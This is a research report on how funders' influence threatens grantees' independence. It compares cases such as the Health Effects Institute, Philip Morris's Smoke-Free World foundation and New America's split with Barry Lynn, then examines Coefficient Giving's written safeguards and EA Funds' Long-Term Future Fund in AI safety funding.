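A firewall inside a newsroom depends on the staff who raise the money, who have the most reason to weaken it. An intermediary puts the barrier outside the grantee. The longest-running example among the five is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which funds research on air pollution.

In the late 1970s American car makers and their regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), disagreed about how much harm exhaust fumes did, and neither trusted the other's science. After talks between the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives, the two sides launched the Health Effects Institute in 1980. Each side supplies about half of its core budget. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the agency's award for 2015 to 2020 at $25 million. In the early years 24 car and engine makers shared the industry's half, according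 to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986). Congress had requested that review from GAO, its own auditors, partly to learn whether the institute was reducing disputes between the two sides.

The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on the members of the Health Effects Institute's board. According to the institute's own slides, the board then appoints two expert committees without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee chooses studies by open competition, and a separate Review Committee examines the results. The institute publishes all results, whether or not they show harm, together with the Review Committee's commentary.

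The institute also publishes its agenda. The EPA says the plan for 2020 to 2025 sets out the major questions on air pollution that the institute expects to arise. Sponsors can tell the institute what they would like to know, but they cannot choose the laboratory, change the method or suppress the results. HEI Energy, a branch that studies oil and gas production, works in the same way, with one committee to select and oversee research and another to judge the finished reports. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists the EPA, ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips, Halliburton and the Hillman Foundation.

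The institute's best-known test came in the late 1990s. In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on very fine particles in the air, relying heavily on two large studies. One of them, by researchers at Harvard, had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and found that people in the cities with dirtier air died sooner. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised its subjects confidentiality, so it asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked the records, repeated the original calculations and tried many other statistical models.

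In 2000 the team reported that the original results largely stood up. Some of its other findings were inconvenient for the EPA. For example, the link with mortality was stronger among people with less education, and sulphur dioxide seemed to matter as well as particles. The EPA went on relying on the two studies. Industry groups had meanwhile taken the limits to court, and in 2001 the Supreme Court mostly sided with the agency. The reanalysis gave both sides an answer that neither had produced, but it did not end the political fight. In 2018 the EPA's leadership proposed a rule to set aside studies whose underlying data were not public, which could have excluded the Harvard work.

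The Health Effects Institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) says the institute's research has played a prominent role in American air quality standards and in companies' choice of technology. This is the institute's own claim, but the survival of the arrangement supports it, since either sponsor could have left at almost any time in four decades if it had thought the other was getting its way.

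Much of the institute's protection comes from its sponsors' opposed interests. Each side pays for research that the other side will believe, and would lose that credibility by interfering. If a study finds that diesel fumes are more dangerous than people thought, the industry may be annoyed, but punishing the institute would show everyone that the findings were damaging. It would also leave the EPA free to rely on its own scientists. The EPA would face the same problem if it tried to punish a reassuring result.

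The drawback is that the institute speaks only on a narrow subject. It reports findings and does not recommend particular policies, so it has little occasion to criticise either sponsor. A campaign group could not accept that limit and still do its job. The scientists the institute funds still have reason not to annoy the Research Committee.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

On paper, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World resembled the Health Effects Institute. It was a nonprofit that funded research with industry money, and it had its own board and rules barring the donor from its decisions. In September 2017 Philip Morris International, which makes Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, pledged the foundation about $80 million a year for twelve years. Its first president was Derek Yach, who had helped to create the international treaty on tobacco control while working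 at the World Health Organization.

By the usual tests, Philip Morris International's grant to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World was generous and on good terms. The company promised twelve years of funding, far longer than most foundations do, and the governing documents gave it no role in choosing research. But within weeks the WHO announced that it would not work with the foundation and urged governments not to either. Early in 2018 the deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health pledged not to take the foundation's money.

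Many of the critics were thinking of the industry's past. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research, which claimed to be independent but helped sustain public doubt about the harm of smoking for decades. It closed as part of the industry's 1998 legal settlement with American states. Researchers who knew this history had little reason to trust a new organisation's bylaws, however well drafted.

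They also objected to the foundation's purpose, which was to end smoking, partly by helping smokers switch to less harmful products. Philip Morris International was then investing heavily in a device that heats tobacco without burning it. The company had shaped the foundation's work at the founding by choosing to endow a mission that suited its business plan, so it did not need to give instructions. It also stood to gain in reputation whatever the studies found, since governments might be more willing to meet a company that had put nearly $1 billion into ending smoking.

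The foundation's spending added to the doubts. Researchers at the University of Bath examined its 2018 tax return and reported in *The Lancet* that Philip Morris International was still its only donor, and that the foundation had spent more on communications than on research grants. New organisations often spend heavily on publicity and make few grants in their first year, so this spending is weaker evidence than the purpose or the history.

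Yach and his supporters had a reasonable case. Around a billion people smoke, governments spend little on helping them stop, and the company could otherwise have put the money into advertising. They argued that people should judge the studies by their methods. That might persuade readers with time to check each study, but most rely on trust. Several medical journals also already refused research funded by the tobacco industry, so a young scientist who accepted a grant could have trouble publishing the results.

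The long guarantee did not last. In 2020 the company and the foundation amended their agreement and sharply cut the yearly payments. In 2023 they agreed on a final payment of $122.5 million. The following year the foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking and pledged to take no more money from the industry. Readers can see this as the foundation finally gaining its freedom, or as proof that its critics were right about the earlier arrangement.

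### New America and Google

In 2017 Open Markets, a team led by Barry Lynn at the Washington think tank New America, was arguing that large technology companies had become monopolies. Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, had until recently chaired New America's board. According to *The New York Times*, Google, Schmidt and his family's foundation had given the think tank more than $21 million since 1999.

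On 27 June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn published a statement on New America's website that praised the decision and urged American regulators to follow it. According to the newspaper, Schmidt told Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, that he was displeased. The statement disappeared from the website and came back within hours. A few days later Slaughter told Lynn that his team of about ten would have to leave. The newspaper published the story at the end of August.

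Lynn said New America had expelled his team for criticising a donor. As evidence, he had the timing and a 2016 email from Slaughter, sent while his team was organising a conference on monopolies. In it she told him that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and asked him to think about how he was "imperiling funding for others".

Slaughter denied that Google was involved in the decision. She said Lynn had repeatedly broken New America's standards of openness and collegiality, and that the think tank had published his team's criticism of Google for years. She later conceded that she had handled the matter badly. Google said it had not threatened to withdraw its money and that it respected the independence of the groups it supported.

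Both accounts could be true. Lynn may have been a difficult colleague, and Slaughter may have found him more difficult because he was upsetting a donor. Mixed motives like these are part of why promises not to retaliate are hard to believe. The 2016 email is the strongest evidence on either side because Slaughter wrote it before the dispute and it connects the team's work with the money. It shows that she felt the pressure, but not that the pressure decided the matter a year later.

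The email also shows that Lynn's colleagues stood to lose from what he wrote, because the money in question paid for their programmes. In a think tank with many teams and shared donors, the most outspoken team endangers the others' budgets, and the president has to answer to all of them. The resulting pressure can silence a team without the donor asking for anything.

Lynn's team left, founded the Open Markets Institute with other donors' money and went on criticising Google, probably helped by the publicity. People who stayed at New America, or who worked at other think tanks with corporate donors, may have concluded that criticising a donor was risky.

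### What the lasting arrangements had in common

The five cases differ too much for a strict comparison, and each is well known because something unusual happened. The table describes each case by four features that might have protected the grantee.

| Case | Funders with opposed interests | Published rules | Outside enforcement | Guaranteed duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Society Covenant | No | Yes | None named | No | Too early to judge; the Compact before it did not prevent the 2016 clause |
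| INN newsrooms | Seldom by design | Yes | INN can refuse membership, but has no power over donors | No | Newsrooms report little interference and some steering through money |
| Health Effects Institute | Yes | Yes | Each sponsor watches the other | Awards of several years | More than forty years of work |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | No | Yes | None | Twelve years, later cut short | Many researchers refused its money |
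| New America | No | None that settled the dispute | None | No | The critical team left |

Published rules appear in four of the five rows, with both good and bad outcomes, so they can't be enough by themselves, but they are useful. A newsroom can point to an independence clause in its grant agreement when a donor asks to see a draft, and outsiders could criticise the tobacco foundation in detail partly because they had its bylaws and tax returns. But a rule can only forbid acts that someone can describe in advance, such as reviewing an article or choosing a laboratory. None of the published rules could have stopped a donor from founding an organisation whose purpose already suited the donor's interests.

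A long guarantee does even less on its own. The tobacco company made the longest promise of the five and changed it after three years with the grantee's agreement. The length also did nothing for the foundation's reputation, because its critics thought it had been created to serve the donor and were not worried that it might lose its grant. A long guarantee helps an organisation that began with its own views and fears losing them, like some of the grantees in Ford's BUILD programme.

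The Health Effects Institute and the tobacco foundation had similar internal rules, and the clearest difference between them is that the institute's funders had opposing interests. The comparison is imperfect because car makers did not have the tobacco industry's record of organised deception about health, and the institute began with a regulator as its partner. Researchers would probably have received the tobacco foundation very differently if the WHO had paid half of its budget and approved its board. But the WHO would also have had to want the same research as the company, and it did not.

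Others can copy this joint funding design only to a limited extent. Car makers and the EPA disagreed about the answer to a question that both needed settled. Foundations that fund the same cause usually agree about the answer, so pooling their money gives a grantee several donors but not opposing ones. The design also suits factual research better than advocacy. Two opposed sponsors could pay for a study of whether a drug works, but they would struggle to jointly fund a group that campaigns to ban it.

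The cases suggest that a group with opinions needs protections that can be enforced, but the record of enforcement is poor. INN can discipline newsrooms but not foundations. The Covenant depends on a council whose government members come from the departments that might break it. At New America, the same person dealt with the donor and decided what happened to the team. INN addresses this problem in one of its standards, for newsrooms that belong to a larger charity. INN asks that the journalists be employed separately and not answer to the charity's board, and that the charity keep their money apart from its other funds. If New America had treated Open Markets this way, an offended donor could still have stopped giving to the team, but Slaughter would have had less reason to worry about everyone else's grants and less power to make the team leave.

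## Documents: what AI safety funders promise in writing

A written promise can fail, as the British Compact did, but it gives a grantee something to point to when a funder breaks it. Without one, a dispute can come down to one side's word against the other's, as it did at New America. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving's written terms matter most because so many organisations depend on its money. Its staff usually choose the grantees without an intermediary such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so a grantee that criticises them is often criticising the people who will recommend or refuse its renewal.

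Coefficient Giving's terms are spread over about ten public pages. A safeguard is "promised" if Coefficient Giving has told grantees in writing that it will provide it. It is "practised without a promise" if Coefficient Giving describes doing it but does not commit to continuing. It is "not found" if it is not in those pages, though a private grant agreement could still include it. Most of the pages are undated, but they use the name Coefficient Giving adopted in November 2025, so they probably reflect its recent practice.

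Other AI safety funders that choose their own grantees include Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, the OpenAI Foundation, the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Their terms may be stricter or more generous than Coefficient Giving's.

### Grant length and restrictions

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited applications for work on AI governance, such as draft laws, safety standards and international agreements, and closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving usually preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It would consider a renewal, possibly larger, once it had more evidence that the project was succeeding.

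Coefficient Giving offers somewhat longer grants to people starting new AI safety organisations. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders, "pre-seed" grants of $200,000 to $2 million last 9 to 18 months and pay for developing an idea and building a team. "Seed" grants of $2 million to $20 million last 18 to 36 months. Even the longest are two years shorter than the grants in Ford's BUILD programme.

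A funder has good reason to start with a short grant, because a new organisation has no record to judge. But a short grant means the founder soon faces another funding decision. An investigation can take three months, so a founder with a nine-month grant could spend a third of it under investigation for the next one. Coefficient Giving also lets founders apply for more money whenever they are ready, even three months after the first grant. This helps organisations that are growing quickly, but it leaves founders few months when they are not applying for funding.

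Coefficient Giving offers unrestricted general support, but applies a higher standard to it than to project grants because the requests are broader and more complex to assess. It also expects an organisation's future plans to "closely align with its own previous successful work". An organisation whose plans differ a lot should apply for a project grant instead. General support therefore gives an established group freedom over its budget, but less freedom to change direction. A think tank known for its work on computer chips that wants to study liability law would probably have to apply for a project grant, and describe the new work to the funder first.

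Grantees with project money also need permission to make significant changes to their activities or budget. They must raise these changes with their programme officer, and Coefficient Giving sometimes has to amend the grant documents. Most funders have a similar rule, which stops grantees from spending safety research money on something unrelated. But it also means the programme officer hears about a change of direction before it happens.

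Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team makes a small number of "experimental" grants that are not renewable, last at most two years and are capped at $300,000. Coefficient Giving tells recipients in advance that these grants will end. In theory, these grantees have less to lose by speaking out, because they have no renewal to risk. But they may still hope for a different grant, and they have less money to spend on looking for other funders.

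### Publications and publicity

Coefficient Giving asks for little control over what grantees publish. Its public pages include no right to review research before publication and no non-disparagement clause, which would forbid grantees from criticizing their funder. Researchers may choose whether to name Coefficient Giving as a funder, in line with the disclosure rules of their field.

The rules that do exist concern announcements of the grant. A grantee can announce its funding without review if it follows Coefficient Giving's guidelines, which ask it to describe the grant as "support" or "funding", not as an endorsement or collaboration. This keeps the funder from seeming to approve of everything the grantee says. It could also help the grantee, because a funder has less reason to be embarrassed by views it has never endorsed.

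When grantees leave the funder's name out of a paper, readers may find it harder to see who paid for the work. Coefficient Giving partly makes up for this by publishing basic information about its grants on its website, including its reasons for making them. It does not usually show grantees this text before publishing it, but they can ask for a draft. It prefers that grantees not discuss a grant publicly until the money has arrived.

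Any binding terms would be in the individual award documents, which could include clauses that the general pages do not mention. But a funder that wanted to control its grantees' research would have to put such a clause in many grantees' documents, and one of them would probably have made it public by now.

### The guidance on criticism

The closest thing to a promise about criticism is *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* (Levine, 2018), which set out the guidance that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave its programme officers on dealing with grantees. Levine acknowledged that potential grantees often fear losing money if they criticise a funder. Staff got little pushback by default and worried that they were making mistakes that others could see but would not mention.

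The guidance asks programme officers to make clear that they welcome criticism, to volunteer criticisms of their own work, and to ask questions that make it hard for a grantee to say everything is fine, such as what the grantee would say if it were complaining about the officer by the water cooler. It also asks them to seek out people who are habitually blunt, or "too powerful to care what we think". Levine says the funder wants critics to feel "rewarded rather than punished" for speaking up, so it tries, when possible, to make some tangible change in response.

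The advice to seek out powerful people implies that people who need the money are less candid, as resource dependence theory predicts. It is a sensible way around the problem, because a professor with a secure post and no grant to lose can tell a programme officer that her strategy is mistaken. But the professor may not know what a small grantee knows, such as how long a decision took or which of the funder's requests diverted the grantee from its own plans.

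Levine also writes that when staff suggest something to a grantee, the grantee occasionally returns with a major proposal to do it, even if it has good reasons to think the idea is bad. Levine therefore advises programme officers to label casual advice as casual, with words such as "This is just an off-the-cuff thought, and I'd defer to your judgment". Levine was unsure that this was the right message and asked readers for better ones. A grantee may well follow the advice anyway, because a polite deferral from someone who controls half its budget is hard to take at face value.

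The guidance also required staff to get approval from decision-makers before expressing strong interest in a proposal, to avoid wasting applicants' time. Levine recommended being open about the chances of renewal and the criteria for it, which would help a grantee judge whether a refusal was fair. But he also wrote that staff often need to hide how interested they are, so that nobody plans around money that may not come. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but together they mean that a grantee can't tell whether a programme officer is reserved because of policy or because they are displeased.

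Grantees cannot enforce these instructions to staff. Levine describes what programme officers "can try" and what the funder wants critics to feel, but he does not say that criticism will never count against a grantee, and he gives no remedy for a grantee who thinks it did. The guidance also mostly concerns private feedback from grantees. It does not cover a grantee that publishes an article arguing that Coefficient Giving has skewed the field's priorities, which is a harder case because the funder's donors and other grantees will read it.

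When Levine invited comments, one reader suggested a prize: each time a grantee changed the funder's mind on something important, the funder could give it a modest extra sum and explain why in public. This would have been stronger evidence than a promise, because later grantees could see that an earlier critic had received money. Staff at Open Philanthropy replied that such rewards would take a fair amount of work to get right, and that they were often looking more for small feedback on how their processes affected grantees than for large changes to strategy, though they welcomed both. Another reader, writing about the animal movement, argued that the funder would hear less disagreement however politely it asked, because groups close to its approach tended to be selected for funding and others were not.

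### Whether the guidance is still in use

Coefficient Giving still has Levine's post on its website, with a note that some of it may be outdated. It repeats the post's opening almost word for word on its current page of answers for institutional grantees, where it says that being a funder brings "unusual challenges" to gathering feedback. It adds that it values all feedback, "especially negative feedback".

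The check on staff who express strong interest has also survived, but its use varies. Coefficient Giving now calls it the "strong interest" stage. Some of its funds use it as standard, and others use it only for large or complex grants. Even funds that normally use it may skip it for a renewal that is not much larger than the previous grant. Skipping this stage is convenient for most grantees, but it gives a senior colleague one fewer chance to look at the case before the programme officer has formed a view.

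In 2018 Levine said that the funder periodically ran its own anonymous grantee survey, similar to the Grantee Perception Report, a standard survey that the Center for Effective Philanthropy runs for many foundations. The funder's current pages on grants and feedback do not mention it. A private survey can help a funder improve, but outsiders cannot learn from it whether grantees feel free to speak. In July 2024 GiveWell sent its first anonymous survey to the organisations it had worked with, and it has since published survey results on its blog. If a funder publishes the answers every year, grantees can see whether others are more or less worried than they are.

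### Anonymous complaints

Coefficient Giving's *Contact Us* page offers a general feedback form that people can fill in without giving a name. They can report possible breaches of ethical or professional standards by its staff or grantees separately, through EthicsPoint, an independent reporting service. EthicsPoint reviews each report before passing it on, and only staff who were not involved in the matter see it.

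This channel is the most concrete safeguard for critics in any of Coefficient Giving's documents, because it keeps the person complained about from handling the complaint. But the final reviewers still work for the funder, and nothing suggests that they can reopen a funding decision. It is also unclear whether refusing to renew a critic's grant would count as a breach of professional standards. Coefficient Giving could easily add a sentence to the reporting page saying that it would.

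Anonymity also gives less protection for this kind of complaint than for most. Suppose a programme officer turns down two AI governance groups, and one of them reports that the reason was an article it had published. Anyone who reads the report will know which group wrote it. The service works better for a complaint that many people could have made, such as one about rudeness at a conference.

People who were never grantees have the least information. In its AI governance call, Coefficient Giving said it did not plan to give feedback on most of the short first-stage applications because it expected to receive many. It encouraged disagreement in principle, saying it expected many strong applicants to hold views "that differ significantly" from those of most of its AI staff, but also said that familiarity with the perspective behind its grants would probably improve an applicant's chances.

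### The conflict-of-interest policy

The public summary of Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* defines a conflict as a clash, or apparent clash, between a staff member's private interests and their work for Coefficient Giving. Each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships that could affect their decisions and must update it at least once a year. The list includes family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and people who support the investigator financially.

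The legal team, in consultation with leadership, then recommends a remedy. Telling the other people who approve the grant may be enough. In more serious cases, an independent reviewer assesses the grant or the investigator withdraws from it. Staff should refuse gifts from grantees when they can do so politely, and must disclose any worth more than $50 that they cannot refuse. They need approval before accepting any outside payment and may not trade in companies on a restricted list.

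The policy also discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees or potential grantees. A board member's legal duty of loyalty to the organisation could conflict with her duty to the funder. Keeping staff off boards also helps grantees, whose directors can discuss the funder more freely when nobody from the funder is in the room. But Coefficient Giving suggests that interested staff could become board observers, who attend meetings without a vote. A director who hesitates to criticise Coefficient Giving in front of a voting member would probably hesitate in front of an observer too.

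These rules are mainly designed to stop favouritism, and every relationship the policy names would tempt an investigator to be too generous to a grantee, not too harsh. But an investigator also has a personal interest in the decision if the grantee has just publicly attacked her strategy. The policy's last category covers any other interest that might cause a conflict, which could include her case, but she would have to recognise her own resentment and report it. Coefficient Giving could add recent public criticism of the investigator or her programme to the list, and bring in another reviewer when it applies.

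The public summary also omits the institution's own interests. If a grantee's report would embarrass Coefficient Giving as a whole, assigning a different investigator does not remove the conflict. The summary describes disclosure to colleagues who approve grants, but not to the public or to competing applicants. It also does not specify whether the investment rules apply to the donors who sit on the governing boards.

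In the policy, Coefficient Giving promises its staff that disclosing too much "will never be held against" them. Grantees lack a similar written promise, though Coefficient Giving evidently recognizes that people will not volunteer awkward information if they expect to be penalized for it.

### The donors' place in decisions

Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, can influence its grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, most of its staff work for two organisations, one that does research and one that investigates and recommends grants. Tuna chairs both boards and Moskovitz sits on both, so the couple hold two of the four seats on each. They can also act at the final stage through the Good Ventures Foundation, which is one of the bodies that formally approve and pay grants.

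It is harder to tell how far they use this position. An older Open Philanthropy post describes a rule of thumb for each programme officer's grants. At least 90% should be grants that Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then one of the organisation's leaders, could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. Up to 10% could be "discretionary" grants, which did not have to meet this standard and went through a much shorter process. Certain senior staff still have a small discretionary pool. The rule gave programme officers considerable freedom, since neither Tuna nor Karnofsky had to agree that every grant was a good idea. But it also meant that staff chose grants with a donor's likely reaction in mind, which a donor at arm's length would not require.

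In 2024 the donors overrode that freedom in part of the portfolio. Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It apologised to the affected grantees and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work. A grantee in one of those areas could lose its funding despite an excellent record and a devoted programme officer.

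In a discussion of the decision on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and time, Moskovitz accepted that there was "a chilling effect from my decisions" on Open Philanthropy's staff. He did not work in their office and was relying on another participant's interpretation of how they felt. He said he had not intended the effect and would try to reduce it. This evidence is second-hand, but Moskovitz had little reason to exaggerate. It suggests that a donor's choices can make the funder's own staff cautious, and they may pass that caution on to grantees without anyone asking them to.

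The table classifies each safeguard in Coefficient Giving's documents.

| Safeguard | What Coefficient Giving has put in writing | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long grants | First AI governance grants usually last one to two years; seed grants for founders last 18 to 36 months | Practised without a promise | Governance call closed January 2026; founders' page undated |
| Unrestricted money | Available to established organisations, at a higher standard than project grants | Practised without a promise | January 2026 |
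| Funding to ease an exit | The farm animal welfare team often pays for one more year, at its discretion | Practised without a promise for farm animal welfare; not found for AI | Undated |
| Non-retaliation commitment | Staff should make critics feel rewarded | Not found | Staff guidance, March 2018 |
| Non-disparagement clause binding grantees | None | Not found | Undated |
| Funder's right to review research | None; grantees may announce grants without review if they follow the guidelines | Not found | Undated |
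| Anonymous complaints | General form, and EthicsPoint reports that only uninvolved staff see | Promised | Undated |
| Anonymous grantee survey | Periodic survey of its own | Practised without a promise in 2018; not found since | March 2018 |
| Donor separate from decisions | Tuna and Moskovitz hold half the seats on both boards | Not found | Undated |

For two rows, the non-disparagement clause and the right to review research, "not found" is good for grantees, because Coefficient Giving does not publicly claim either power over them.

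### Why a funder might not promise

Coefficient Giving's public documents contain no promise not to retaliate against critics, but this does not show that it retaliates. A funder that punished critics could publish such a promise as easily as any other, and many funders that would never punish anyone have probably not thought to write one. Coefficient Giving has also admitted, more openly than it needed to, that grantees are afraid.

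It may have good reasons for not making the promise. For example, its staff only recommend grants and cannot speak for everyone who approves them. If a programme officer had assured a grantee in 2023 that its criticism would not affect its renewal, and Good Ventures then left the grantee's field, the grantee might have thought the officer had lied. A promise would have to come from the donors as well, or cover only what the staff recommend.

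Think tanks are especially hard to protect in AI policy, because their work consists of opinions and Coefficient Giving judges applicants partly on their strategic judgment. If a think tank publishes an article arguing that Coefficient Giving is wrong to fund research on voluntary company standards, a reviewer who supports that research will naturally trust the think tank's judgment less. If Coefficient Giving promised to ignore the article entirely, she would have to disregard evidence that she is supposed to consider under the published criteria.

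A commitment could also burden staff, who would have to answer each claim of a breach and might have to disclose frank opinions about the grantee's work that they had written for colleagues. Lawyers might advise against any wording that a disappointed applicant could take to court. Some funders may find such a commitment insulting, because it implies that they would otherwise retaliate.

The cost of handling claims and the limits on what staff can promise seem to be serious objections, but mainly to a broad guarantee. A funder could make a much narrower one, for example that public criticism of the funder or its staff will not lower a grantee's rating when staff recommend renewals, and that a second reviewer will take over if the grantee has criticised the investigator. The British government made a broader promise in its Civil Society Covenant, even though that promise covers far more organisations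 and the government has less control over the departments that have to keep it than a funder has over its own staff. Coefficient Giving already has most of what it would need, since it keeps lists of conflicts, brings in independent reviewers and employs an outside service to receive complaints.

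## Case histories of regranting and pooled funds in AI safety

Under Coefficient Giving's written terms, its own staff evaluate any grantee that criticises them. A group that wants someone else to evaluate it can apply to a regrantor or a pooled fund. People in AI safety have set up several of these since 2017. It is fairly easy to find out who funded each one and who chose its grantees, but much harder to find out whether anyone spoke more freely as a result.

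### EA Funds and Open Philanthropy

EA Funds runs grantmaking funds that anyone can give to, and each fund's managers choose the grants. It began in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports people who try to do as much good as they can. The most important fund for AI safety was the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers mostly had other jobs. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026, an average of about $43,000 each. Many large foundations do not make grants that small.

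In a public update in August 2023, EA Funds listed the Long-Term Future Fund's close ties to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Over the previous year, Open Philanthropy had paid a substantial part of the budgets of the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, and all of EA Funds' running costs. The chairs of both funds also worked at Open Philanthropy and ran the funds as volunteers. Asya Bergal became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later. Max Daniel, who had chaired the Infrastructure Fund since mid-2021, joined in November 2022. Their supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds. A researcher who fell out with Open Philanthropy and turned to the Long-Term Future Fund would therefore have been applying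 to a fund chaired by an Open Philanthropy employee.

Parikh argued that the fund was more independent than these ties suggest. Most of its money had come from other donors, and Open Philanthropy attached few restrictions to what it gave. But he also described several conversations with fund managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he or the Open Philanthropy official who assessed EA Funds thought necessary. This fits Pfeffer and Salancik's point that managers act on their own interpretation of what a funder wants. The managers may also have deferred because they respected Open Philanthropy's judgement, and outsiders could not have told the difference. Either way, an applicant whom Open Philanthropy had turned down probably had a worse chance at the fund, which might otherwise have given it a second opinion.

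Open Philanthropy's staff proposed a separation early in 2023. A few months before, the FTX Future Fund, a large grantmaker that relied on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had closed when the exchange collapsed. Since then, both Parikh and Open Philanthropy had become keener on a second, visibly independent grantmaker. They hoped it would bring more varied views into funding decisions and make small projects less reliant on one funder. It could also back work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. Open Philanthropy agreed to help pay for the second grantmaker partly to make people more comfortable criticising Open Philanthropy, which Parikh thought would be good for both Open Philanthropy and the field. EA Funds did not propose any way to measure whether people became more comfortable doing so.

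The two organisations started with personnel changes. Daniel was to step down on 2 August and Bergal in October. EA Funds said it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy again, though this was not a strong commitment. Parikh would take advice from a board member who did not work at Open Philanthropy. These changes required very little of Open Philanthropy, but they removed the most obvious reason for an applicant to think the two funders were the same organisation.

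### The 2:1 match

Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with a match. For six months it would give $2 for every $1 that others donated to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. The size of the match therefore depended on what other donors thought of the funds. Zabel wrote that the purpose was to make the funds less dependent on Open Philanthropy's evaluation of them, and that people should not necessarily read the match as a strong endorsement.

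Open Philanthropy would not match donations from any funder that gave the two funds together more than $5 million a year, or that seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel explained that matching such donors could make the funds "more dependent on current major donors". A single donation of $1.75 million would have used up one fund's whole match. If another of the field's largest funders had made that donation, the fund would have relied on two dominant donors instead of one.

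The table shows how the match would have affected the Long-Term Future Fund. Its managers were confident that they could spend $1 million a month on projects good enough to fund. The first row is Parikh's forecast, and the other two follow from his figures.

| Monthly income of the Long-Term Future Fund | Donations | Match | Total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations as Parikh forecast | $120,000 | $240,000 | $360,000 | $640,000 |
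| Donations rise enough to meet the need | $333,000 | $667,000 | $1,000,000 | None |
| The match ends and donations stay at the forecast | $120,000 | None | $120,000 | $880,000 |

Parikh calculated that donors could close the gap by giving another $213,000 a month, or about $1.27 million over six months, but this leaves out the $3.5 million cap on Open Philanthropy's match. With that increase, donors would have given about $2 million in six months, and a full match would have cost Open Philanthropy $4 million. To reach $6 million under the cap, donors would have had to give $2.5 million, more than three times the $720,000 that Parikh expected.

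Under his forecast, Open Philanthropy would also have supplied two-thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's income, though most of the fund's money had previously come from other donors. For six months, the fund would have depended less on Open Philanthropy's opinion even as it depended more on its money. The match also increased the influence of ordinary donors, because a donor who stopped giving $1,000 a month would have cost the fund $3,000 a month.

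The match protected the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees because Open Philanthropy could not remove an individual critic from the fund's list of grants. It could only let the whole match lapse, which would have hurt hundreds of uninvolved people. But Open Philanthropy kept some influence over direction, because the match applied only if the funds went on operating broadly as they had. It also promised nothing beyond the six months, though it said it might continue at a lower rate.

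Parikh expected that the separation would force EA Funds to spend much more of its time raising money and to reject applicants it thought promising. EA Funds would also have to replace two chairs, and it had found it hard to hire fund managers before. The separation would hurt the applicants it turned away, who often had the fewest other sources of funding.

### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

The fund lasted about three more years. Its managers stepped back and closed it in 2026, when it still had about $3.7 million. Parikh explained why in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and did not mention pressure from any donor.

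One reason was that few other funders made grants in AI safety in 2017, but several now run large programmes for technical research, policy and people changing careers. Another was that the managers had better uses for their time. The fund had relied on people who worked mainly on AI safety and judged grants on the side, because Parikh thought that full-time grantmakers seldom develop deep judgement about the field. One of the managers, Oliver Habryka, had just started a new funding platform, Lightcone Commons.

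The reason most relevant to independence was that CEA housed the fund and carried the legal risk for its grants. Some of the grants Parikh most wanted to make were awkward for a charity, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy. Others put CEA's reputation at risk. Over time, he wrote, he found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". He thought this was a reasonable trade for CEA to make, but he did not want to make it himself.

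The separation from Open Philanthropy removed one source of influence over the fund's grants but left CEA's influence in place. A manager could still avoid proposing a grant even if no donor objected to it, so an applicant with an unusual plan could have lost out without CEA ever seeing the application. Other regrantors probably face the same limit, because most fund managers work inside a charity that is responsible for the grants they make.

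Parikh chose not to hand the fund to a new team, because he thought donors had trusted the particular people who ran it. This is honest towards donors, but it shows how much an intermediary can depend on a few individuals. A grantee that had spent years earning the managers' confidence would have to start again with somebody else.

The old managers kept control of three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other projects, and planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons. This put Habryka on both sides of the arrangement, so his organisation waived its fees. A reader replied that the larger conflict of interest was in choosing who got the money, since many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the people choosing. The reader thought this was inevitable in so small a field, and acceptable as long as people recognised it.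 These ties also limit how much independence any intermediary in AI safety can offer, because the new decision-maker often knows the previous one.

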